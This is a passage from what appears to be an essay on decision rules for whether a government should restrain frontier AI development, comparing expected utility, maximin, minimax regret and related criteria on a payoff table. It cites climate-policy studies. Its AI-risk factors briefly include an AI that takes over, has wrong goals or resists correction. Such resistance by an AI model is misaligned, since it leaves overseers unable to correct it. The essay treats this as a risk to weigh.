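and RESTRAIN averages −200/4 = −50. Sufficient compensation is the difference, 1,042.5.

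This figure depends on how the government divides up the possibilities, even when a new division adds no information about AI. The catastrophe column covers both loss of control and engineered pandemics. If each has its own column with the same payoffs, the five columns get a probability of one-fifth each and the price falls to 634. Splitting the transformation column in two instead raises the price to 1,834. With six kinds of catastrophe, each in its own column, restraint is better even without payment.

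Growiec and Prettner give an example of the same problem. They divide the path to disaster into four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are wrong from the start, and whether it resists correction if its goals go wrong later. Assigning each a probability of one-half gives a 19% chance of doom, while treating "doom" and "no doom" as equally likely gives 50%.

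More formal ways to represent ignorance also give conflicting results. Millner compares two methods for choosing a prior for an unknown scale parameter, such as the one in Weitzman's model. One requires that changing the units add no information, and it leads to a fat-tailed forecast. The other maximises entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and leads to a thin-tailed forecast. A defender of expected utility can reply that governments should use their best estimates instead of equal weights, but this helps only if those estimates are good enough to use.

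### Repairs for undefined expectations

Some philosophers keep unbounded utility and change how the rule handles gambles that have no expectation. One proposal is to use the weak expectation, which is the number that the average payoff per play approaches, with a probability that tends to 1, as the game is repeated. For the Pasadena game, it is ln 2.

The density 1/(2x²), used earlier for development, has no weak expectation. Its extreme payoffs are slightly too likely, so the average of a million plays is about as unpredictable as the average of a thousand. Even when a weak expectation exists, it describes a long run of plays rather than a single choice.

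Another repair is to ignore outcomes with tiny probabilities, but the value of development can then depend on the probability threshold, as it did on the cut-offs for size. Suppose that gains are twice as likely as losses of the same size, with density 2/(3x²) for x ≥ 1 and 1/(3x²) for x ≤ −1. If an official ignores the largest gains and the largest losses, each group having a total probability of one in a thousand, the expected value of development is about 2.4. It rises to 4.7 with a threshold of one in a million and 7.0 with one in a billion. Ignoring small risks one at a time can also leave out a large combined risk. A thousand separate catastrophes, each slightly less likely than one in a million, add up to a total risk of almost one in a thousand.

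Tarsney relies instead on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each payoff level, and a better chance of reaching at least one. This rule can compare gambles that have infinite or undefined expectations. For example, it ranks a 90% chance of playing the St. Petersburg game above a 10% chance.

Tarsney argues that stochastic dominance can guide more choices than it seems to, because people who care about the total value in the world are also uncertain about a large background payoff that their choice does not affect. Without that payoff, an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 1 does not dominate a certain 0, because it may leave the player worse off. Suppose the chance that the background payoff lies more than a given distance above or below its centre falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 3 units of distance.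 If this payoff is added to both options, the gamble has a better chance than the certain 0 of reaching any given total, so it dominates.

With the same background uncertainty, a gamble that usually loses 1 cannot dominate a guaranteed 0 unless its chance of winning is at least 28%, no matter how large the prize is. More background uncertainty lowers this threshold. Tarsney can therefore recommend many ordinary gambles without requiring anyone to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

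However, the rule often gives no answer. If the density 1/(2x²) describes the payoff from development, a guaranteed payment never dominates development, because development always offers some chance of a larger gain. Adding a background payoff with thinner tails does not change this, so the rule does not determine what guaranteed payment would justify restraint. Tarsney also assumes precise probabilities and a background payoff that is independent of the outcome of the choice. The second assumption is hard to accept here because an AI catastrophe could destroy much of what a government counts as background.

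### How far the answer depends on utility

Bounded utility avoids these difficulties, but someone has to choose the function for a whole society. Millner shows that this is harder than measuring what individuals want. Suppose that a person's utility is −(0.1 + c)^(−φ), where c is consumption relative to today's level and a higher φ means greater aversion to low consumption. Suppose also that the share of people with φ above x is e^(−x). Everyone's utility is finite even at zero consumption, but the population average is −∞ whenever consumption falls below about 27% of today's level, because as φ rises, the loss in utility grows faster than the number of people shrinks. In a real population the average would be finite, but a few very risk-averse people could dominate it.

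Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this view could lower his cut-offs.

Nordhaus suggests testing how much the tails matter by repeating an analysis with ever rarer events included. Suppose that planners ignore earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can then add rarer earthquakes and recalculate the safe distance. If it settles at some value, they have an answer, but if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists. Nordhaus concludes in the published version of his argument, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

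The compensation example passes this test at a risk aversion of 2. When the prize rises from 55 times today's consumption to infinity, the consumption that the payer must offer rises only from 2.7 to 2.9 times today's level. The example fails under log utility, where the offer rises from 33 times today's level for the 55-fold prize to about 520 times for a 1,000-fold prize and about 370,000 times for a million-fold prize.

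A government that accepts a ceiling on utility therefore hardly needs to know how large a transformation could be, but it still needs to know the probability of extinction, p. With an infinite prize and a risk aversion of 2, the payer must raise consumption to 1/(7p) times today's level, which is about 14 times if p is 1% and 1.4 times if p is 10%. If p is above about 14%, the government should restrain development without any payment.

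## The case for maximin

Maximin requires no probabilities, whereas expected utility needs the probability of extinction even when utility has a ceiling. Under maximin, the government finds the worst payoff in each row of the payoff table and chooses the row whose worst payoff is highest. In the notation used earlier for dominance, it chooses the option a with the largest value of

min w(a, s), taken over every state s.

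The statistician Abraham Wald introduced maximin in 1945, according to Sinn (1980), who preferred to treat unknown states as equally likely. The mathematician Sniedovich notes that, despite its obvious limitations, Wald's rule is the dominant approach in modern robust optimisation, the search for decisions that hold up under the worst values of uncertain data.

### What maximin requires on the payoff table

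The worst payoff from DEVELOP is −1,000, in a catastrophe, and the worst from RESTRAIN is −200, if a rival breaks out. RESTRAIN's worst payoff is 800 higher, so sufficient compensation is zero. The government would hold back even if doing so lowered its payoff by up to 800 units in every state. The 5,000 in the transformation column doesn't affect this choice, and neither would an infinite gain. Fat-tailed gains therefore don't cause the problems for maximin that they cause for expected values.

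Maximin also avoids some of the arguments about measurement. It needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, so governments that share a ranking will agree even if they differ in risk aversion. However, the ranking has to cover the whole table, because the rule compares a catastrophe in one column with a rival's breakout in another. Dividing a column in two doesn't change the price under maximin, although it did under equal probabilities. Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (first published in 1972), treat the irrelevance of such divisions as part of what complete ignorance means. On their axioms, a choice can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each option.

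Suppose officials decide that a catastrophe is not credible and remove the catastrophe column. The worst payoffs become −50 for DEVELOP and −200 for RESTRAIN, so restraint needs 150 in compensation to match development. The payer owes this only if a rival breaks out. Promising 5,000 if a transformation occurs would not change the ranking, because the worst case for restraint would still be −200. Under maximin, help matters only if it arrives in the state where restraint does worst. A defence guarantee, or a right to use an ally's AI systems after a breakout, would meet this requirement better than a share of future profits.

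The same example shows a weakness of maximin. If the payer promises exactly 150 after a breakout and nothing otherwise, RESTRAIN yields 0, 0 and −50 in the three remaining columns, while DEVELOP yields 20, 5,000 and −50. Maximin ranks the two equally even though DEVELOP weakly dominates. If the promise rises to 151, DEVELOP no longer dominates and maximin selects RESTRAIN, so the government gives up 5,000 in a transformation to be better off by 1 after a breakout.

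### When its defenders would use it

Hardly anyone recommends maximin for every choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on the state of the world. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is better by 1, even though the second option's best outcome is better by 8. Defenders of the rule therefore try to specify when it applies.

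The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known conditions for using maximin. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and without being able to repeat or renegotiate the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought maximin was rational when these people have little or no basis for estimating probabilities, when they can live with the minimum it guarantees and care relatively little for gains above it, and when the other options could bring outcomes they could not accept. He compared this caution to buying insurance, which does not require a fearful temperament. The economist John Harsanyi replied that people in this position should assume they are equally likely to end up in any place in society and choose the principles with the highest average utility.

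Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities a minor role and rested the argument on the other conditions. This makes maximin easier to apply to AI, since rough estimates of the risk would not rule it out. But Rawls also came to accept that maximin alone could not justify his principle that economic inequalities should benefit the worst off. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains, some competing principles also guarantee everyone an adequate minimum, so rejecting them does not avoid an unacceptable outcome. A similar difficulty arises if a government can develop AI carefully enough that the worst case is tolerable. Rawls's argument then gives no reason to prefer restraint to careful development, even if the case against reckless development is strong.

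In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a "core" precautionary principle for environmental policy. In one of his examples, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein repeats in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take B, as maximin recommends. Gardiner also required that the outcomes be realistic, so that only credible threats count. He argued that climate change meets all the conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that precaution takes many forms, including several used in navigation, and that no single principle captures them.

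In *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar case about energy. He started from the observation that the worst consequence of nuclear power is worse than that of fossil fuels, which counts against nuclear power under maximin. Elster later wrote that under uncertainty it is rational to act as if the worst were bound to happen, provided that the options have the same best consequences. Two ways of generating electricity could plausibly meet that condition, but the best outcomes of DEVELOP and RESTRAIN differ by 5,000. Sunstein remarks that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which Gardiner also discussed, now look badly out of date as examples, which suggests that views about which worst cases are credible can change from one generation to the next.

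In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy. He was answering critics who argued that governments should not restrict AI on the basis of risks that nobody can quantify, and he points out that governments already act on poorly quantified risks from pandemics and climate change.

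Two parts of Tokson's argument are hard to reconcile with maximin. He accepts that regulation would be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocked probably outweighed the uncertain harms, but maximin gives those benefits no weight. He also suggests estimating the risk of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of its components, and a government able to do that could use expected utility instead. His practical proposal was modest. He supported California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models but was later vetoed. Such requirements might sacrifice little of AI's potential benefits, so they come much closer to meeting Rawls's conditions than forgoing frontier AI altogether.

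### Sunstein's objections and replies

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. But in *Averting Catastrophe*, he accepts that it may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic.

Sunstein's mildest objection is that the argument for maximin may be trivial. Anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe of unknown probability, and anyone would choose the better worst case if the best cases were equal. Real precautions usually cost much more than $1 and bring risks of their own. He concludes that a useful defence of maximin must cover cases where following it is expensive.

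Economists have long complained that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome, while the other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown, and the example supplies them. He grants that the complaint has force when officials know roughly how small a risk is, for instance that it lies between 0.02% and 0.05%.

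Other critics deny that anyone ever lacks probabilities. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices from which an observer could infer probabilities, but the dogs may have no objective basis for judging the risks. He asks how anyone could decide whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

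Sunstein finds it harder to dismiss the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that a risk is above 1% and below 5%. Such bounds may be enough to settle a decision without maximin, for instance when even the lowest estimate of a rule's benefits exceeds its cost. He replies only that cases of pure Knightian uncertainty do occur, and that people are living with some of them now.

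Applying maximin to every danger could also exhaust a country's resources. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many serious but lesser hazards with probabilities as high as 90%. Removing even one of the possible catastrophes might leave nothing to spend on the lesser hazards, even the very likely ones. A government that adopts maximin for AI must therefore explain why it does not apply it to every other technology that might cause a disaster.

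### Giving up a transformation

The loss from precaution is unusually large when a technology might bring what Sunstein calls "miracles", extraordinarily high payoffs with a low or unknown probability. He sees them as a possible mirror image of worst cases. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, calls them "wonders" and observes that they make people wealthier and healthier, while catastrophes make people poorer and sicker. An official who counts remote catastrophes but disregards equally remote wonders needs a reason to treat them differently.

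In the payoff table, development meets Rawls's requirement that the rejected option could end in an outcome few people would accept. Restraint guarantees a minimum of −200, and whether people could live with that depends on what the rival does with its lead. But Rawls also requires that the chooser care little for gains above the minimum, and the transformation is worth 5,000. If it included longer lives and cures for major diseases, few governments could say they cared little about it.

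A ceiling on utility partly solves this problem. In Jones's model, people with a risk aversion of 2 are already near the ceiling. A government that thought this was true of its own people, and expected AI to bring only wealth, would come close to meeting Rawls's condition. It would not meet the condition if AI also made lives much longer, because the ceiling does not limit the value of extra years.

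The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that maximin is redundant where Rawls's conditions hold, because assigning equal probabilities and maximising expected utility leads to the same choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains the reply that assigning equal probabilities creates an illusion of control and gives no special weight to catastrophe. In the payoff table, the two methods disagree, with a price of 1,042.5 under equal probabilities and zero under maximin. They disagree because the transformation is so valuable, and when it is that valuable, Rawls's conditions no longer support maximin.

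Some philosophers defend maximin without assuming that the forgone gains are small. *Justifying precautionary policies* (Aldred 2013) appeals to incommensurability, the idea that some losses are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Aldred argues that the greater the uncertainty, the less incommensurability is needed to justify precaution. Catriona McKinnon appeals to justice between generations. She compares wasting money on needless climate precautions with leaving later generations a barely habitable planet, and argues that protecting the worst off takes priority over raising total benefits, even when the riskier policy has a far better best case.

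McKinnon's argument is harder to apply to AI. If AI development might cure fatal diseases, some of the worst-off people under restraint are those who die early because there is no cure. Each of them may lose as much as a victim of the catastrophe. The catastrophe would have far more victims, but that makes no difference under a principle that ranks policies only by how badly off the worst-off person is. A defender could argue instead that a government's duty not to harm its people overrides its weaker duty to benefit them. That would explain why a catastrophe caused by the state's own AI programme matters more than a missed transformation, but many governments would reject this moral claim. Without Rawls's condition about gains, the case for maximin depends on a moral claim of this kind, because ignorance of the probabilities is not enough to support the rule.

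Compensation can make maximin easier to defend. If the payer promises 200 after a breakout, the guaranteed minimum rises to today's level of 0. If it also promises a share of the gains from any transformation, the government gives up less by holding back. That share doesn't count under maximin, but the promise brings the choice closer to the circumstances in which Rawls thought maximin reasonable.

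To judge whether maximin is appropriate, Sunstein considers how much worse one worst case is than the other and what the government loses by avoiding the worse one. He thinks maximin is most attractive when the worst cases are far apart and the possible gains are similar. Here the worst cases differ by 800 and the best cases by 5,000. Sunstein holds that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases. He still considers it reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, and he includes AI among his examples.

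### Unlimited losses and the choice of scenarios

If the losses from development are fat-tailed and have no maximum, development has no worst case. Maximin can still favor restraint as long as the losses from restraint are limited. If a country can lose at most 200 through restraint, then restraint has the better worst case whether officials cut off their estimates of the losses from development at 1,000 or at 1,000,000.

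The comparison fails if both options have unlimited losses. If each worst case counts as minus infinity, the options tie, and no finite payment can break the tie. A floor on utility keeps expected utility finite but does not solve this problem. Suppose nothing is worse than extinction and either option might lead to it, for example because another country's systems could cause it. The worst cases are then the same, so maximin ranks the options equally even if the risk is 1% under restraint and 90% under development.

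The rule is also very sensitive to which scenarios officials include, so people who disagree about AI policy can each reach the answer they want by arguing over a single scenario. Removing the catastrophe took the government from having 800 units to spare to needing 150. Officials could instead add a scenario in which a rival conquers a country that held back, with a payoff of −1,500 for RESTRAIN. If development did no worse than −1,000 in that scenario, restraint would need 500 units.

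Gardiner's credibility requirement is supposed to prevent this, but it is hard to apply without some judgement of probability. David Resnik, a philosopher who proposed a different precautionary principle, tries to separate plausibility from probability. He counts a threat as plausible if it fits scientific knowledge and has suitable precedents or analogies, even if it is almost impossible. Under maximin, such a threat could then determine the choice. Setting a minimum probability would avoid that result, but the government would then need the kind of estimate that maximin was meant to make unnecessary.

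### Using several forecasts at once

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, lets a government use whatever it knows about the probabilities. Officials start with a set of forecasts, each giving a probability to every state. They calculate each option's expected utility under every forecast and choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. If the set contains only one forecast, this is the same as maximizing ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible forecast, it includes those that make each option's worst state certain, and the method becomes maximin.

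For example, suppose that index units count as utility and that officials put the chance of a rival's breakout at 10%. They place the chance of catastrophe between 2% and 20% and the chance of transformation between 5% and 20%, with modest gains taking up the remainder. The forecast least favourable to development has a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of transformation:

0.20 × (−1,000) + 0.65 × 20 + 0.05 × 5,000 + 0.10 × (−50) = 58.

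Restraint has an expected payoff of −20 under every forecast, so compensation of 78 is enough. If the lowest credible chance of transformation is 2% instead of 5%, development's lowest expected payoff falls to −91.4 and the government should restrain without payment. The method is less extreme than maximin, but the compensation depends on the most extreme forecasts in the set, for which the evidence is likely to be weakest. If even one forecast gives development an expected utility of minus infinity and restraint's lowest expected utility is finite, the method favours restraint however optimistic the other forecasts are.

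### Weighing the worst case against the best

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, suggested another compromise in 1951. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces it to a series of short notes he wrote for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. The government chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

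α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff).

DEVELOP then scores 5,000 − 6,000α. With an unconditional transfer c, RESTRAIN scores c − 200α, so the compensation needed for RESTRAIN to match DEVELOP is 5,000 − 5,800α, or zero if that figure is negative.

| Weight on the worst case (α) | Score of DEVELOP | Score of RESTRAIN without payment | Sufficient compensation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
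| 0.5 | 2,000 | −100 | 2,100 |
| 0.75 | 500 | −150 | 650 |
| 0.9 | −400 | −180 | 0 |
| 1 | −1,000 | −200 | 0 |

Above a weight of about 0.86, the government restrains without payment. Under this criterion, unlike maximin, a payment that arrives only in a transformation has value. At equal weights, a promise of 4,200 in that state alone would be enough for the government to restrain.

There is no agreed way to choose α. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* argues that only equal weights are rational, although it uses the criterion to combine upper and lower probabilities rather than payoffs. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, treats α as a political judgement about how pessimistic to be. Officials would decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and an oversight agency could publish benchmark weights so that departments did not each choose their own.

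Farber's approach gives very different results for climate change and nanotechnology. He supposes that climate change might destroy $1,000 trillion of value or bring $1 trillion in benefits. Even with a weight of only 0.01 on the worst case, doing nothing costs about $9 trillion. Nanotechnology could bring large benefits as well as large harms, so Farber thinks pure precaution is inappropriate there. He thinks his approach would justify some caution but probably not a halt to research. Like nanotechnology, frontier AI has a large upside, but its worst case may be as bad as the one Farber considers for the climate.

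For fat-tailed risks, Farber suggests cutting off the tail at a plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight to make up for the worse outcomes left out. The choice of cut-offs then matters even more than it does for expected values. With the density 1/(2x²) used earlier, development had an average of 3.45 when gains above 1,000,000 and losses above 1,000 were ignored. Hurwicz's criterion with equal weights and the same cut-offs gives it 499,500, because the largest gain gets half the weight however improbable it is. Without cut-offs, the score combines plus infinity with minus infinity, so it is undefined for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

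*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) extends the idea by ordering an option's payoffs from worst to best and giving each position its own weight. With equal weights on the four payoffs in the table, the price is again 1,042.5. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a related method that uses probabilities but gives more weight to worse outcomes. It starts with the worst payoff and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected utility uses r(p) = p, while a cautious person might use r(p) = p². With equal probabilities and the squared function, the catastrophe gets a weight of 7/16 and the transformation 1/16. DEVELOP then scores about −137 and RESTRAIN −87.5, so restraint needs no payment.

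Buchak argues that people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are, especially about a one-time gamble. When officials choose for people whose attitudes they do not know, she thinks they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. This would support limits that sacrifice large gains to avoid even a fairly small risk of disaster, but a good enough outcome could still justify taking the risk.

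Her approach can also give an answer where ordinary expected value does not. Under the squared function, the St. Petersburg game is worth only $3. For development with the density 1/(2x²), the gains contribute a finite amount while the losses still contribute minus infinity, so restraint is better without payment. The gains are finite in both cases because squaring small probabilities makes the upper tail much thinner. If the chance of a gain larger than x fell as slowly as 1/√x, and losses followed the same pattern, the value of development would again be undefined.

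## The case for minimax regret

A government that follows maximin gives no weight to the 5,000 it would miss in a transformation. Minimax regret counts that missed gain as a possible loss from restraint and compares it with the possible loss from development in a catastrophe. Leonard Savage suggested the idea in a 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald. Dominitz and Manski recount that Savage thought it too pessimistic to look only at worst cases.

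Regret in this sense is a quantity and has nothing to do with anyone's feelings. For each state of the world, take the best payoff that any available option would give and subtract the payoff of the option in question. In the notation used earlier, the regret of option a in state s is

max w(d, s) − w(a, s), with the maximum taken over every available option d.

The government finds the largest regret of each option across all the states, then chooses the option for which that figure is smallest.

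### Regret in the payoff table

In a catastrophe, RESTRAIN has the best payoff, 0, and DEVELOP has a regret of 1,000. DEVELOP does best in the other three columns, so it has no regret there. RESTRAIN has a regret of 20 if gains are modest and 5,000 in a transformation. If a rival breaks out, RESTRAIN loses 200 and DEVELOP loses 50, so RESTRAIN has a regret of 150.

| Option | Catastrophe | Modest gains | Transformation | Rival breaks out | Largest regret |
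|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DEVELOP | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| RESTRAIN | 0 | 20 | 5,000 | 150 | 5,000 |

Without compensation the government therefore develops, whereas under maximin it would restrain for nothing.

Now suppose the government would receive an unconditional transfer c for holding back. In a transformation, restraint falls short by only 5,000 − c. In a catastrophe, a government that developed has lost 1,000 and has also turned down the money, so its regret is 1,000 + c. These remain the largest regrets of the two options near the point where they meet:

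5,000 − c = 1,000 + c, so c = 2,000.

At that price each option has a largest regret of 3,000. More generally, let G be the most by which DEVELOP beats RESTRAIN in any state before payment, and L the most by which RESTRAIN beats DEVELOP. Sufficient compensation is then

c = (G − L)/2,

or half of the forgone gain minus the avoided loss. If L is at least as large as G, the government needs no payment.

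The formula contains a half because each unit of an unconditional payment lowers the largest regret of restraint by one and raises the largest regret of development by one, so 2,000 units close a gap of 4,000. A payment made only if a transformation occurs lowers the largest regret of restraint but leaves the largest regret of development at 1,000, so the payer must promise 4,000. This is still cheaper on average than an unconditional 2,000 if the payer expects to pay less than half the time.

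A promise of 4,000 in the catastrophe column alone would work just as well, because turning it down would raise the regret of development to 5,000. This is odd because the money would go to a country that had already escaped disaster by holding back. Any division of 4,000 between the two columns is enough.

With only two options, minimax regret gives the same price as expected utility with a probability of one-half on catastrophe, one-half on transformation and zero on the other columns. This is a serious weakness if officials know something about the odds. They may be confident that a catastrophe is much more likely than a transformation, even if they can't put a number on either, and the rule does not use that belief.

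Splitting a scenario in two does not change how much compensation is sufficient, but ruling one out can. Sufficient compensation falls to zero if officials rule out a transformation, and rises to 2,510 if they rule out a catastrophe instead. It rises no further because a government that refused the money might end up with only modest gains.

### Two kinds of mistake

Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin because it measures how much is lost by deciding without knowing the true state. A doctor can err by giving treatment A when B is better, or B when A is better. Minimax regret counts each error according to how much it harms patients.

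In a conventional trial, medical researchers allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment if it is no better than the old one, but a 10–20% chance of rejecting it if it is better. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov objected that hypothesis-testing theory gives no reason for these percentages and ignores the size of the loss from each error. When a decision depends on data, the regret in a given state of the world is the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the resulting loss.

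The same calculation applies to a government that will develop frontier AI only if safety tests overturn a presumption of catastrophe. Suppose that, relying on the tests, it would approve 5% of catastrophic programmes and block 20% of transformative ones. With the payoffs in the table, the expected regret is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for wrong approvals and 0.20 × 5,000 = 1,000 for wrong refusals, so the government should make the tests easier to pass. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100,000, the expected regret for wrong approvals would be 5,000 and the tests should be stricter. The rule has no built-in preference for caution or progress, so the estimates of G and L matter all the more.

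### Whether machine learning could remove the need for the rule

A government would not need minimax regret if it could work out which state of the world was true. Dominitz and Manski argue that current machine-learning systems show no sign of making this possible for what economists call identification problems, an important class of gaps in knowledge that remain however much data of the same kind researchers collect.

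Election polls are an example. In US polling from May 2024 that Dominitz and Manski examined, fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about non-respondents, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. A larger poll with the same response rate would barely narrow the range. Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents with similar characteristics, so the figure is only as credible as that assumption.

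Dominitz and Manski reviewed published machine-learning research and found that developers generally make the same kind of assumption, often by filling gaps with artificial data. They found no use of weaker assumptions that would give a range instead of a single figure. They do not rule out an approach that nobody can yet imagine, and they acknowledge that they cannot see what companies keep private.

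The logical part of the argument is stronger than the survey of published methods, which is weak evidence about what future systems will do. The world has been through neither a transformation nor an AI catastrophe, so existing records do not show which of them development would bring, and a more capable analyst could not learn this from the same records either. Such an analyst could still help by finding better assumptions. For example, a well-supported theory of how AI systems acquire goals in training might justify deleting a column from the payoff table.

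### Dividing the choice

Sometimes a planner can use both options at once. Suppose that survival is between 40% and 70% under treatment A, and between 30% and 90% under treatment B. The largest regret is 50 percentage points if everyone gets A and 40 if everyone gets B. If all patients must receive the same treatment, minimax regret selects B, while maximin selects A for its higher minimum. Manski showed that a planner who can divide the patients can reduce the largest regret to about 22 points by giving B to 50/(50 + 40), or about 56%, of them and A to the rest.

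For the payoff table, let x be the share of development, and assume that every payoff scales in proportion. The regret is 5,000(1 − x) in a transformation and 1,000x in a catastrophe. These are equal when

x = G/(G + L) = 5,000/6,000,

so the government would carry out five-sixths of the development and have a largest regret of about 833.

Compensation would then increase restraint gradually. If the government is paid a fraction of an offer c in proportion to its restraint, its best share of development is (5,000 − c)/6,000. An offer of 2,000 reduces development to one-half. Complete restraint requires an offer of 5,000, the upper limit set by dominance, because for any smaller offer a government that can divide its choice keeps some development as insurance against missing a transformation.

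This result depends on Manski's assumption that the treatment one person receives does not affect anyone else, which probably does not hold for frontier AI. A bad drug harms the patients who take it, but an AI system that escapes human control could harm a whole country, however small the programme that built it. If any development exposes the country to the full loss of 1,000, a partial programme gives up some of the gains without reducing the worst loss. Full development then weakly dominates every partial programme, and the government must again choose between full development and none. Several countries could divide the options among themselves, but a catastrophe that crosses borders would cause the same problem.

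A government could instead draw lots, with a five-sixths chance of developing. This has an expected regret of about 833 in both extreme states, but once the lots are drawn, the country faces all the consequences of one row. Few citizens would accept that as a way to spread the risk.

### Results from climate policy

Economists have applied minimax regret most fully to climate change, where they also disagree about which model is right. In *Communicating Trade-offs amid Controversial Science*, Iverson (2012) used Nordhaus's 2007 model of the climate and economy to look for compromises between people most worried about environmental damage and people most worried about growth. He found that doing too little was a worse mistake than doing too much, which gave a strong argument against inaction.

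Similar methods can handle disputes about technology. Estimates of what the Kyoto climate agreement would cost the United States once differed by a factor of five. One source of such differences is disagreement over whether technology for cutting emissions improves by itself or in response to prices and research spending. In *Model uncertainty and energy technology policy*, Cai and Sanstad (2015) treated these rival accounts as states of the world and computed a single path of emissions cuts that minimised the largest regret across them.

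*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) included an ethical disagreement among the possible states. It combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, to represent different views about how much weight future generations should receive. Minimax regret favored a discount rate of about 2% and, under most assumptions about costs and damages, kept warming below 2°C. The low rate may partly result from how present values are calculated. A permanent loss of 1 a year has a present value of 100 at a discount rate of 1% but only about 14 at 7%, so regrets tend to look larger to people who care more about the future. Officials who included moral views among the states in a decision about AI would have to justify measuring regret under those views on a common scale.

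In July 2026, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues published a much larger exercise, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population and growth, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions and five accounts of climate damage. For each structure, they found the emissions path with the highest expected welfare, then tested that path in all 100 structures and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 pairs. They averaged over the numbers inside a structure where they had probabilities for them, and used regret only for the choice between structures.

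The path with the smallest maximum regret cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050, earlier than about 80% of the candidate paths. Its expected peak warming averaged 2.2°C and did not exceed 2.6°C in any structure, while some other paths reached 5°C in some structures. When Rennels and colleagues gave every structure equal probability and maximised expected welfare, emissions reached zero almost 30 years later. Minimising average regret instead of maximum regret made little difference before 2050.

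The results favour fast cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about 15 times as high. The worst cases came from model structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

However, the study covers abatement costs less well than the other side of the comparison. Its two accounts of these costs come from the same model and differ mainly in when the world can begin removing more carbon than it emits. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that few suitable cost models were available. A wider range might have included some in which rapid cuts are very expensive, which would have raised the regret from doing too much. The researchers also assumed that governments never revise their plans as they learn, which would be even less realistic for AI.

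Three climate papers support the view that minimax regret is less extreme than maximin. *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty* (Rezai and van der Ploeg, 2017) found that maximin led to substantial caution and minimax regret to moderate caution. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of the field, also describes minimax regret as the less conservative method. *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2026) recommends minimax regret for climate policy because it avoids maximin's "extreme conservatism" and needs no probabilities.

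Minimax regret supports fast emissions cuts in most of the climate models because the larger mistake there is to do too little about the danger. In the payoff table, the larger mistake is to miss the transformation, so the same rule supports developing AI. The climate results therefore don't show that the rule would favour precaution about AI.

### How an unchosen option can change the result

Regret depends on the best available option in each state, so adding an option can change how the existing ones compare. If a payer offers 2,100, slightly more than the compensation needed, the largest regret is 2,900 for RESTRAIN and 3,100 for DEVELOP, so the government chooses RESTRAIN.

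An official points out that the country could also run a crash programme to build frontier AI. It would yield −4,000 in a catastrophe, 20 if gains are modest, 9,000 in a transformation and 0 if a rival breaks out.

| Option, with 2,100 on offer for restraint | Regret in a catastrophe | Regret in a transformation | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
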